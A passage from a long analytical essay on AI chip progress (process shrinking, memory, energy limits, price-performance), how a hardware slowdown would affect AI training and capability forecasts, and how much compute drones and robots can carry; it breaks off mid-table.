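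That means shrinking accounted for between 1.6 and 3.3 of the twelve doublings. Finer lines accounted for five of the sixteen doublings that Moore analysed in 1975, so the share has probably fallen, though by less than Dally's list suggests. Dally's main conclusion holds even at the upper end, because if shrinking contributed a factor of ten, everything else contributed a factor of 500.

### Specialised chips on an older process

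An article in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, *Defying Moore*, separates design from process in another way. It asks how much faster an AI chip would become if its maker moved the same design from 12 nm to 3 nm and kept the die the same size. The answer depends on what the chip spends its time on:

speed-up = 1 / (r_memory/s_memory + r_arithmetic/s_arithmetic + r_delay/s_delay)

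Each r is the share of running time that goes on one kind of work, and each s is how much faster that work becomes. For language models the article puts 64 per cent of the time down to arithmetic and 10 per cent to delays, which leaves 26 per cent for moving data to and from memory. Arithmetic becomes 14.5 times faster, because 6.7 times as many circuits fit on the die and each runs about 2.2 times as fast. If delays shrink with the square root of the extra circuits, they improve by a factor of 2.6. Memory does not speed up at all, since its connections don't depend on small transistors:

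1 / (0.26/1 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9

Even infinitely fast arithmetic would leave the result below four. Chipmakers usually fit faster memory to each new generation, so real products improve by more than this. Doubling the memory speed in the same formula gives 4.7, but the extra gain comes from the memory, not from smaller transistors. In a test against the measured speed-up from Nvidia's V100 to its A100 on six standard AI tasks, the model was right once and overestimated the gain five times, so 2.9 is unlikely to be too low for the case it describes.

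They then designed a specialised 12 nm chip called Galileo and compared two versions of it with Nvidia's newer chips.

| | Galileo G7 | A100 | Galileo G5 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 12 nm | 7 nm | 12 nm | 5 nm |
| Die area | 498 mm² | 840 mm² | 830 mm² | 840 mm² |
| Peak 16-bit operations per second | 324 trillion | 312 trillion | 590 trillion | 756 trillion |
| Power | 200 W | 250 W | 350 W | 350 W |
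| Inference speed relative to the Nvidia chip | 2.5 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Training speed relative to the Nvidia chip | 2.2 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |

G7 has about the same peak speed as the A100, so its advantage comes from keeping the arithmetic units busy. Galileo leaves out hardware that AI doesn't need, such as circuits for 64-bit numbers. Its memories send data to the units that will need it without a request, and one transfer can serve several units.

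Nobody has built Galileo, however. The results come from a performance model, and a real chip would also need software good enough to persuade developers to leave Nvidia's. The tasks tested include image recognition, speech and an older language model called BERT, but not today's very large models. The H100 outperforms Galileo at training BERT because it can switch to 8-bit numbers, though the researchers say Galileo could use them too.

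The comparison also favours design over process, since it sets a specialised chip against a general one. A company with access to 5 nm could build Galileo on that process and benefit from both. At 12 nm, a version with the H100's full peak speed would have been too large to print. The study therefore makes a good case that design can make up for two generations of process once, against a less specialised rival.

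### Memory and packaging

Memory has a large role in the formula above because moving a number can take far more energy than calculating with it. Dally lists the energy needed to read a 32-bit number as 5 picojoules from a small memory beside the arithmetic unit, 50 from a larger memory elsewhere on the chip and 640 from a separate memory chip. Multiplying two such numbers takes 3.7 picojoules. These figures are for old technology, but the imbalance remains. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives about 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit operation and about 5 for reading a single bit from main memory.

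A chip can fetch less data from memory if it uses each number many times after fetching it. When a language model processes a prompt, it handles all the words together, so the chip can fetch each parameter once and use it for every word. The model then generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to fetch all the parameters again for each token.

A model with 100 billion parameters of 4 bits each takes up 50 gigabytes. The B200's memory delivers 8 terabytes per second, so reading the model once takes about 6 milliseconds. Computing one token takes about 200 billion operations, which the chip could finish in 10 microseconds at peak speed. With a single user, the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99 per cent of the time. Data centres avoid this by serving hundreds of users together, so that they read each parameter once for all of them. A robot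 running its own model has only one user. Shorter numbers help here too, because halving the bits halves the data to read.

Chip designers have responded by placing high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips, next to the processor in the same package. The B200 has 192 gigabytes of it. The link between the B200's two dies carries 10 terabytes per second, while its connection to other GPUs carries only 1.8, so what a designer can fit into one package matters a good deal. Manufacturers join these parts using a technique called advanced packaging. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than processor dies, limited the production of AI chips in 2025.

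Memory now seems to be improving faster than arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in the total memory bandwidth of AI chips at 4.1-fold a year. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, measured by an index that includes memory and links between chips, while computing power alone had grown 2.6-fold. Much of this growth comes from selling more chips, but the gap between the two rates suggests that newer systems are better suited to running agents than their peak speeds imply.

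### Which gains can come again

Dettmers argues that each improvement of this kind can happen only once. He is nearly right about complex instructions. Dally puts their remaining overhead at about 11 per cent, so eliminating it would increase the work done per joule by only about an eighth.

Number formats have gone from 32 bits to 4 in three halvings, and only two more are possible before a number is a single bit. A 2-bit number has four values, and Nvidia already uses clipping and scale factors to make 4-bit numbers usable. Dally hopes to get more accuracy from the same number of bits. One option is to store the logarithm of each number, which turns multiplication into addition, as on a slide rule. In his 4-bit example the largest rounding error is 9 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for ordinary floating-point numbers. Adding logarithmic numbers is awkward, but a circuit can sort them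 into a few groups, sum each group and convert only the totals. The advantage over floating-point is small, and he concedes that the format has had little commercial success.

Sparsity could bring further gains if chips skipped more than half of the parameters, or also skipped zeros in the intermediate results. Putting more dies into one package will also make a "chip" faster, but it does little for performance per dollar or per joule because every die adds its own cost and heat.

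If another halving of the bits brought a factor of 2, instructions 1.12 and sparsity 2, the combined gain would be about 4.5 times, compared with 800 times from the same three sources between 2012 and 2024. Dally, a senior executive of the company that sells the chips, was more hopeful in 2024. He expected about a tenfold gain from sparsity, number formats and more efficient data movement, but did not forecast that the earlier hardware gains would repeat. He expected a further 10 to 100 times from smaller and more specialised AI models, which are software improvements.

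### Measured trends in price and energy

Sales data show no slowdown so far. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar rose by 49 per cent a year (90 per cent interval: 36 to 66 per cent) between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, a rate that doubles it every 1.7 years. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a switch to shorter numbers does not count as progress by itself. By this stricter measure, the gain from the K20X to the B200 is about 630-fold instead of 5,000-fold.

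Price-performance improved unevenly, rising by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. By the end of 2025 the GB300, a later Blackwell chip, offered 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar. Nvidia makes the H100 and the GB300 with similar processes, so this improvement came with very little shrinking of transistors. The trend also predates the sales data. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 is 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, which again comes to about 49 per cent a year over nine years.

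These figures use peak speeds, which a chip does not reach while waiting for memory. They also depend on profit margins. Google's TPU v6e has a calculated performance per dollar 5.9 times that of Nvidia's H100, partly because Google pays little more than the manufacturing cost, while Nvidia's customers also pay its margin. Average price-performance could therefore rise without any technical progress if more companies used their own chips. Rahman's (2024) earlier estimate of about 30 per cent a year, in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, predates the surge in Blackwell sales, so the higher figure is weak evidence of a lasting acceleration.

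Cheaper transistors probably contributed little to the improvement in AI chips. *Defying Moore* estimates that the cost per transistor halved between 12 nm and 3 nm, but fell by only 4 per cent between 5 nm and 3 nm.

Energy efficiency has improved a little more slowly than price-performance. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) found that operations per joule in leading AI chips doubled about every two years. Its data stop before Blackwell, but Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, with entries up to September 2026, still shows gains of roughly 40 per cent a year. TSMC projects that logic will become 2.3 times as energy-efficient by 2029, which is about 18 per cent a year if the projection covers five years. Better chip design would then have to provide about half of the trend.

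### How far energy per operation can fall

Ho and colleagues estimated how long such gains can last. They start from a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer described in 1961. Erasing one bit of information must release at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat, where kT is the same thermal energy that sets the voltage floor. At room temperature the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A real transistor needs considerably more, because random thermal motion would otherwise flip bits by accident. Another recent analysis, Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, puts the practical floor for reliable logic at about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per switch. Today's best transistors use about 100 times as much.

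An arithmetic step takes many switches, and each one also has to charge a piece of wire. Ho and colleagues add the two costs:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Q | Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| N | Switches per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| C | Capacitance of the wires | 0.2 to 2 pF per cm |
| L | Length of wire per switch | 12.5 to 190 nm |
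| V | Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V |

The lower figure for N comes from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. It needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch in any one step. The upper figure allows for control circuits and other overhead.

The formula omits leakage. A chip with as many transistors as the H100, 80 billion, would lose about 520 watts to leakage with an older type of transistor, but only about a hundredth of a watt with the lowest leakage the researchers found for fin-shaped transistors. They therefore treat leakage as negligible as long as the voltage does not fall too far.

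If every quantity takes the middle value of its range on a logarithmic scale, switching and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, which together allows about 10¹⁶ operations per joule. The researchers instead drew values at random many times. In most draws, the energy use of either switching or wires is well above its middle value and makes up most of the total, so the average is lower, at 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule.

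The comparison with the H100, which does about 1.4 × 10¹² sixteen-bit operations per joule, assumes that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. This puts the limit at about 207 times the H100's efficiency. If efficiency improved by 40 per cent a year, chips would reach the limit in about 16 years, or around 2039.

One standard deviation is a factor of five either way, so the remaining improvement could plausibly be anywhere from about 40-fold to 1,000-fold, which would end the trend between about 2034 and 2044. Converting between number formats adds more uncertainty. The B200 does about 10¹³ four-bit operations per joule if it skips no zeros and draws 1,000 watts. Compared directly with the limit, that leaves room for about a 470-fold improvement. This is more than the converted figure gives for the H100, because today's chips gain only a factor of two from going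 from eight bits to four.

The optimistic end of the ranges is hard to reconcile with the limits on transistors. The shortest wires are based on a gate pitch of 2.5 nm, while imec expects 39 nm in 2038. At 0.1 volts, even an ideal transistor, which needs 60 millivolts for each tenfold change in current, could change its current only about 46-fold between on and off, far less than a chip with billions of transistors needs. If gate pitch falls only to 38 nm and the voltage to 0.5 volts, and everything else keeps its middle value, the room for improvement shrinks from 207-fold to about 47-fold. If the capacitance of the wires also stays at 2 picofarads per centimetre, as it has since at least 2007, the room shrinks to about 15-fold. Improvement of 40 per cent a year would use that up in about eight years from 2023.

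The estimate excludes main memory because the only wires it covers are those inside the arithmetic unit. At 5 picojoules per bit, fetching one 4-bit number takes 20 picojoules, about as much as 94,000 operations at the limit. A chip near the limit would have to reuse each number tens of thousands of times, or have memory that used far less energy, before the saving in arithmetic noticeably reduced its total energy use.

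Electricity is still a minor part of the cost of AI computing. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If chips keep getting cheaper, electricity will make up a growing share of the cost, and a minimum energy requirement for computing would eventually limit how far its price can fall.

The estimate covers only conventional digital chips, so other kinds of hardware may not be bound by it. It excludes light-based connections, carbon nanotubes, circuits that calculate inside the memory, and analogue circuits, which represent numbers by continuous quantities such as charge. Mamaluy and colleagues favour analogue circuits because a digital multiplication takes thousands of switches, while an analogue circuit could do the same with a few movements of charge. They aim to use 100 to 10,000 times less energy per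 operation than today's complete systems. However, such circuits would need transistors designed for different qualities, and small differences between devices would affect the results.

Reversible logic would reduce energy use the most. Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, so a circuit that never erases any could in principle use less energy than the limit. Such a circuit charges and discharges its transistors gradually and recovers most of the energy that an ordinary chip turns into heat. Ho and colleagues think it would be very hard to build with today's technology, because designers would have to rework the circuits to synchronise their signals.

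## What slower hardware would do to AI progress

Nobody can yet observe what happens to AI when chips stop improving, but past training runs give a way to estimate it. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The models improve much more slowly. Asterisk cites a 2020 finding by OpenAI that ten times as much training compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, by about 11 per cent. Each further reduction of that size takes another tenfold increase, so developers who rely on scaling need compute to keep multiplying.

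### More chips, longer runs and better chips

Epoch AI splits the growth in training compute since 2018 into three sources. Each year, developers of large models used 1.69 times as many chips, trained for 1.53 times as long and had chips that were 1.41 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, more chips account for about 40 per cent of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for just over a quarter. The three factors multiply to 3.6, but training compute grew about 4.2-fold a year over the same period. The two numbers differ because some models lack one or more of the figures.

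A faster chip helps a developer on a fixed budget only if its price rises by less than its speed. Price-performance, which has improved 1.49-fold a year, is therefore a better measure than speed of what developers would lose if hardware stalled. If training compute grows fivefold a year and better chips account for a factor of 1.49, higher spending has to account for the remaining factor of about 3.4. Epoch AI's separate estimate that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year is consistent with this.

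As an illustration, suppose a developer wants 625 times as much compute as today. At fivefold growth this takes four years, since 5⁴ = 625. If chips stopped improving and spending kept growing at the same rate, it would take

ln 625 / ln 3.36 ≈ 5.3 years

The developer would have to pay far more, as well as wait an extra 16 months. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of a current frontier training run at about $500 million. A run 625 times as large would cost about $63 billion if chips kept improving and about $313 billion if they did not, and investors might well refuse to provide the larger sum.

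### When the other sources run out

Longer runs will probably stop contributing first. A developer who wants a finished model by a certain date can start early with today's chips and methods, or start later with better ones and train for less time. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, the useful work done by a run of length L that ends on a fixed date is proportional to

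L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that each year hardware price-performance improves 1.35-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. That makes g about 1.4 a year and the best length 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's own result. At the current rate of lengthening, frontier runs would reach this limit around May 2027 (90 per cent interval: August 2025 to September 2029). If chips stopped improving, developers would gain less by waiting, and the best length would rise to about 11 months.

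Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that if training runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow 3.2-fold a year instead of 4.8-fold. Even that pace cannot last, because training runs can't outgrow the world's supply of chips indefinitely, and the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

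The table extends the illustration to these cases and removes a factor of 1.49 a year from each growth rate to represent a complete stall in chip progress.

| What limits training compute | Growth a year | Years to 625-fold | Growth if chips stall | Years to 625-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new: the present trend | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| Runs stop getting longer | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.1 | 8.4 |
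| Training grows only as fast as chip supply | 2.5 | 7.0 | 1.7 | 12.4 |
| Spending stops growing | 1.5 | 16 | none | never |

The same stall causes a delay of 16 months in the first row and more than five years in the third, and it ends all further growth in the fourth. Better chips matter most when developers can no longer make up for the lack of them by spending more.

Developers could offset some of a hardware slowdown. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025, so they could take a larger share. They could also put more of their research compute into final training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research compute this way in 2024. Raising that to 50 per cent would allow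 a run five times as large, equal to one year of growth on the present trend. The shift would leave much less compute for experiments and could happen only once.

Construction time also limits how fast developers can add compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* says that a developer can rent a modest number of chips almost at once, but needs about half a year to buy tens of thousands, one to two years to build a data centre, and four to five years if a new chip factory is required. Investors want to see what one generation of models earns before they pay for the next, and they have to wait longer each time. The paper estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. Simple extrapolation puts a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer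 lead times would delay it to about 2035.

Spending has not slowed since that forecast. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's compute spending was tripling each year and Anthropic's was quadrupling, with Anthropic spending nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. But the longest delays in the forecast begin at investments of around $300 billion, so the main part of the forecast is still untested. A hardware stall would make those delays start sooner, because the same amount of computing would take more chips, buildings and power stations.

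The effect of slower hardware progress is clearest in electricity use. Suppose a training run draws 100 megawatts (a round number for illustration) and the computing speed of such runs grows 3.2-fold a year. If energy efficiency improves by 40 per cent a year, as it has lately, a run will need 2.7 gigawatts after four years. If efficiency doesn't improve, it will need 10.5 gigawatts, roughly the consumption of ten million American homes. Epoch AI finds that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, and today's largest are approaching one gigawatt.

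A stall would also have one effect in the other direction, making the total stock of chips grow faster for any given rate of purchase. Data centres replace working chips partly because newer ones do more for the same money and electricity. If nothing better came along, owners could keep old chips running until they wore out.

### Progress in algorithms

Developers also learn to do more with the same compute. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when a new method reaches the same performance with half the training compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on its original training measure fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Estimates for other measures range from threefold to tenfold a year. The tenfold figure covers the whole process of making a model, including training after the initial phase. Bengio and colleagues give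 a range of twofold to sixfold a year.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. On a logarithmic scale, better chips account for about 15 per cent of that growth, compared with 25 per cent of the growth in compute alone. If compute stopped growing, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would still raise effective compute 625-fold in just under six years.

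That result rests on the doubtful assumption that algorithms would improve as fast without more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many improvements bring most of their benefit in very large training runs. Frontier developers have made gains by a factor of tens of thousands, while those who train small models have gained much less. Cunningham and colleagues put the paper's estimates at 2.5-fold a year for frontier models and 1.5-fold for small ones. If that is right, a developer whose compute stops growing would get less from new methods and have more trouble finding them, since the benefits of some appear only at a scale that nobody could afford to test.

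*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the same uncertainty with a straight line that relates a model's capability to the logarithm of its training compute. New algorithms might raise the whole line, which helps every developer equally, or make it steeper, which helps developers with the most compute more. The paper's main estimate assumes that they raise the whole line. Researchers would have to compare progress at very different scales to tell the two effects apart, and the paper leaves that for future work.

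### A model of a compute slowdown

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) work out the consequences of the view that algorithms depend on compute. They measure progress by the time horizon, a metric from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On software tasks, the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

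Their first assumption is that the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute:

Y = F(A × C)

The second is that new algorithms come from experiments, and that the compute available for experiments, E, sets the pace:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ describes how much extra experiments help, and β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate is constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. At the current growth rate of compute, this takes only months.

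They also assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of research compute. Then

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 per cent. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates for years, which in this model could happen only if γ was constant. It follows that time horizons grow in proportion to the growth of compute. If compute grew twofold a year instead of fourfold, which halves the logarithmic rate, the doubling time of the time horizon would go from seven months to fourteen.

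If chips stopped improving altogether and spending kept growing as before, compute would grow a quarter more slowly. In this model, the seven-month doubling time would then lengthen to about nine months. The earlier estimate of 15 per cent is smaller because it assumes that algorithms improve independently.

To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues looked at Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of language models from Meta and Alibaba. Models within a family vary in size but share nearly the same training methods, so they differ mainly in compute. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and a single slope explained about 91 per cent of the variation within families and tests. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, some of which had too little training data for their size. Adjusting for this raised the share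 explained to 95 per cent. The evidence is limited because it covers only two families and most of the time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending plans to 2030, under which compute growth slows from about 2028, and then assumes that growth stays at the 2029–30 rate. It projects that AI will reach a 50 per cent time horizon of one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. In the same forecast, AI reaches 80 per cent reliability on one-month tasks seven years later than the trend suggests. This delay is longer because AI reaches the harder goal later, so more of the progress towards it happens while compute is growing slowly.

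That seven-year delay comes entirely from slower spending, because the forecast assumes computing per dollar keeps improving at its past rate. A hardware stall would add to the delay. If spending grew by 20 per cent a year and computing per dollar by 49 per cent, better chips would account for more than two-thirds of the growth in compute. If chips stopped improving, the growth of time horizons would slow by the same proportion.

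Researchers' labour surely contributes to new algorithms, as experiments do, but including it changes the result only slightly. With estimates for OpenAI, halving the growth of compute then slows the growth of time horizons by about 45 per cent instead of 50. If the flattening in the largest Llama and Qwen models is real, delays get longer, and the one-week milestone at 50 per cent reliability slips by seven years instead of two.

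Recent history is a bigger problem for the model. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, the best score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, while models without this technique improved by 6. Training compute did not grow faster to match, so the new method gave developers more capability from a given amount of training compute. But reasoning models use much more compute to answer each question, which the model leaves out, so the faster improvement doesn't show that AI can progress without hardware.

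The forecast is also limited to software. METR (2026) reports that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks. For making coffee in the real world, one Claude model had a time horizon of about two minutes. Time horizons may be growing equally fast for such tasks, but the dates forecast for one-month software projects are weak evidence of when a robot could do a month's work.

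### If AI speeds up its own research

Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model excludes the possibility of algorithms improving ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. This might happen if AI systems could do the work of AI researchers and good ideas were scarcer than the compute to test them. Slower hardware would then matter little. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, argues that there is a good chance a lack of compute would not prevent this acceleration.

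Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback would have to be. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The loop accelerates without any outside help if

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

They set the first term to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set the last term to 6.5, based on studies of how capability, measured on Epoch AI's index, rises with training compute. The loop can then sustain itself only if the middle term exceeds 1/6.5, meaning that one extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent, based on how much AI engineers say the tools help them. The product is about 0.6, so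 the loop is currently too weak to sustain itself, although they think it is getting stronger.

The estimate is uncertain. Technical workers surveyed reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic reported about fourfold for one of its models, and the researchers consider such figures hard to interpret. Below the threshold, AI would still speed up research, but research would need growing supplies of compute or people to keep accelerating. Automated researchers also run on chips, and the compute they use is not available for experiments. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

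Even above the threshold, the acceleration might be short. Suppose training has two steps that each take half of the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total compute needed falls only to 50.5 per cent of the original, and progress stalls until somebody improves the other step. AI could also become much better at work that a computer can check quickly, such as making code run faster, while improving more slowly at tasks that need data from the physical world. Robots could then gain little from the acceleration.

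Forecasters surveyed in a pilot study also doubted that six years' worth of AI progress would happen in two. Bengio and colleagues report that specialists in AI forecasting gave this a median probability of 20 per cent, while generalists with strong forecasting records gave it 8 per cent.

### The forecast of GPT-5 in 2040

In 2023 the Asterisk essay said that a future in which memory holds AI back "looks like getting GPT-5 in 2040". OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

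The calculation started from a six-month training run in which chips spent about 2.5 months moving data to and from memory. The essay assumed that developers would accept at most twice that delay. Memory bandwidth had grown 30-fold in 20 years, or about 19 per cent a year, so the essay concluded that training compute could grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. On Epoch AI's trend of fivefold growth a year, a 17-fold increase takes less than two years.

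The essay wrongly assumed that memory traffic has to grow in step with compute while bandwidth follows the slow trend of ordinary memory chips. A training run uses thousands of AI chips, each with its own memory, so adding chips also adds bandwidth. Developers can also reuse each parameter for more text once a chip has fetched it, and the stacked memory beside AI chips improved much faster than ordinary memory. The essay mentioned such stacks but doubted they could help much, because of their price and the heat they trap.

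The name "GPT-5" is a poor test of the forecast, because OpenAI can give it to any model. The forecast was evidently about a jump in scale, and OpenAI has not said how much compute GPT-5 took. Cunningham and colleagues note that compute figures for models since 2024 are scarce in general. Growth in training compute across the industry is a fairer test, and the memory-limited scenario fails that too.

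It was only one of several scenarios, however. The essay also projected that training compute would grow 100- to 1,000-fold by 2030 if memory limits eased by a factor of ten. It put the recent trend at about 2.5-fold a year, or 631-fold by 2030, but the training compute of frontier language models was growing fivefold a year. At that rate, compute grows 100- to 1,000-fold in three to four years, so even this projection was too low. The essay mentioned a surge of investment only as a possibility.

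### How far growth could go by 2030

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, argues that Moore's law caps AI because growing processing power made modern AI possible and that growth is ending. According to the essay, better algorithms can't replace that growth for long, because the largest savings come early. In sorting, for example, the big improvement came between 1956 and 1959, and later methods have added little. The essay adds that data would eventually limit progress from both hardware and algorithms. Readers objected in the comments that much better algorithms must be possible, because people learn from far less data than AI models do. The author agreed that the point about algorithms was the essay's weakest.

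All exponential growth ends, but that doesn't tell us when growth in AI compute will end. The essay bases its date mainly on predictions that Moore's law would stop around 2025, and treats the law as if it determined how fast AI compute grows. But AI compute also grows when companies buy more chips and train for longer. These depend little on transistor density, and they account for about three-quarters of the growth since 2018.

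Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates how large a training run chip production could support. Its central estimate for 2030 is 9 × 10²⁹ operations, with a range from 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰, or 5,000 to 300,000 times the compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. If training compute grew fivefold a year from GPT-4, developers would reach the central estimate around the end of 2029, so chip supply would allow roughly the present pace until 2030 with little to spare. They would reach the low end of the range by the middle of 2028.

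Bengio and colleagues likewise conclude that exponential growth in compute, data and algorithmic efficiency is technically feasible until about 2030. They are less sure that it will happen, because returns on investment may disappoint and experts disagree about energy and data. They cite four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which considers all four plausible. The scenarios range from a standstill in AI progress to systems that match people at most cognitive work by 2030.

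Data could become scarce before chips do. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum analysis, argues that some recent designs work best with about 240 tokens for each parameter in use at a time. A training run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations would then need 400 trillion tokens, more than the estimated 240 trillion in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Developers can repeat the same text about five times before the benefit fades, and they can add images, video and text written by AI. If data runs short first, a slowdown in chips would delay AI progress less than the earlier calculations suggest, because developers would have less use for extra compute.

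Limits on spending give a firmer date for a slowdown. If a $500 million training run became 3.5 times as expensive every year from 2026, it would cost about $75 billion in 2030 and more than $3 trillion in 2033. Spending growth would have to slow sharply between 2030 and 2033, whatever happened to transistors. By then, imec expects the spacing between gates to have almost stopped shrinking. Further growth in compute would depend mainly on how much more arithmetic designers could get from each dollar and watt.

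## How much computing a drone or robot can carry

Drones and robots seem likely to be affected first if chips stop improving, because they cannot compensate by carrying more chips. Each machine also needs its own computer, while a data centre can share its chips among many users. The effect would also depend on how much computing their work needs, which is sometimes very little.

### Weight, battery, heat and price

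Take a drone that draws 200 watts in flight. A 20-watt computer raises this to 220 watts, so the battery lasts 200/220 as long as before, a loss of about 9 per cent. The computer's weight usually costs more than its electricity. In the ideal case, the power a drone needs to hover is

P = √( (mg)³ / (2ρA) )

where m is the drone's mass, g the acceleration due to gravity, ρ the density of air and A the area that the rotors sweep. Power therefore grows with the mass to the power of 1.5. If the computer, its heat sink and its mounting add a tenth to the drone's mass, the motors need 231 watts instead of 200. With the computer's own 20 watts the total comes to 251, and the drone loses 20 per cent of its flight time. A bigger battery helps less and less, because the drone has to lift that too.

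*The Role of Compute in Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2019) models this effect for a DJI quadcopter. A heavier computer raised the drone's power draw from 527 to 687 watts, an increase of 30 per cent, although the paper gives it as 20 per cent. The extra mass also made the drone slower, so it spent longer in the air, and the energy used per mission rose from 180 to 490 kilojoules.

A faster computer can also save energy. *MAVBench* (2019) measured the power drawn by a small drone and found that the rotors used most of the energy and the computer only a little. But in a mapping test, processing five times as fast cut the drone's total energy use almost fourfold, because a drone that maps its surroundings quickly can safely fly faster and finish sooner. Slow progress in chips could therefore hold back a drone's speed and range as well as its intelligence, at least until its motors become the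 limit.

Small drones have the least battery energy to spare for computing. According to *Roofline Model for UAVs* (2022), a mid-sized research quadcopter has a 3,830 milliamp-hour battery, while the tiny Crazyflie has a 240 milliamp-hour one. At the usual 3.7 volts of a single lithium cell, the Crazyflie's battery holds about 0.9 watt-hours. A 7-watt computer would drain it in under eight minutes, even with the rotors off.

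Robots on wheels or legs do not have to stay airborne, so they can carry much more. If a walking robot draws 500 watts, a 130-watt computer shortens its working time by about a fifth. The same computer would shorten the 200-watt drone's flight time by almost two-fifths, before counting the computer's weight. A drone's rotors help cool the computer by blowing air over the heat sink. A robot with a closed body needs fans, or has to slow its processor down when it gets hot.

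The price of the computer matters most for machines that fly only once. A $30,000 data-centre chip that runs for five years costs about 70 cents an hour. A $100 computer on a one-way drone that flies for 20 minutes costs $300 per hour of use.

### Memory bandwidth in robot computers

When a robot runs its own AI model, the processor has to read all the parameters from memory for each token it generates, as it does when a language model serves a single user. A model with 7 billion parameters of 4 bits each takes up 3.5 gigabytes. If the memory delivers 200 gigabytes per second, the processor can generate at most 57 tokens a second, however fast its arithmetic is. A robot arm that needs seven tokens for each command, one for every direction of movement, would get about eight commands a second.

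The table applies this calculation to three of the Jetson computers that Nvidia sells for robots, with the B200 data-centre chip for comparison.

| | Orin Nano Super | AGX Orin | AGX Thor | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak operations per second (trillions) | 67 | 275 | 2,070 | 20,000 |
| Memory (GB) | 8 | 64 | 128 | 192 |
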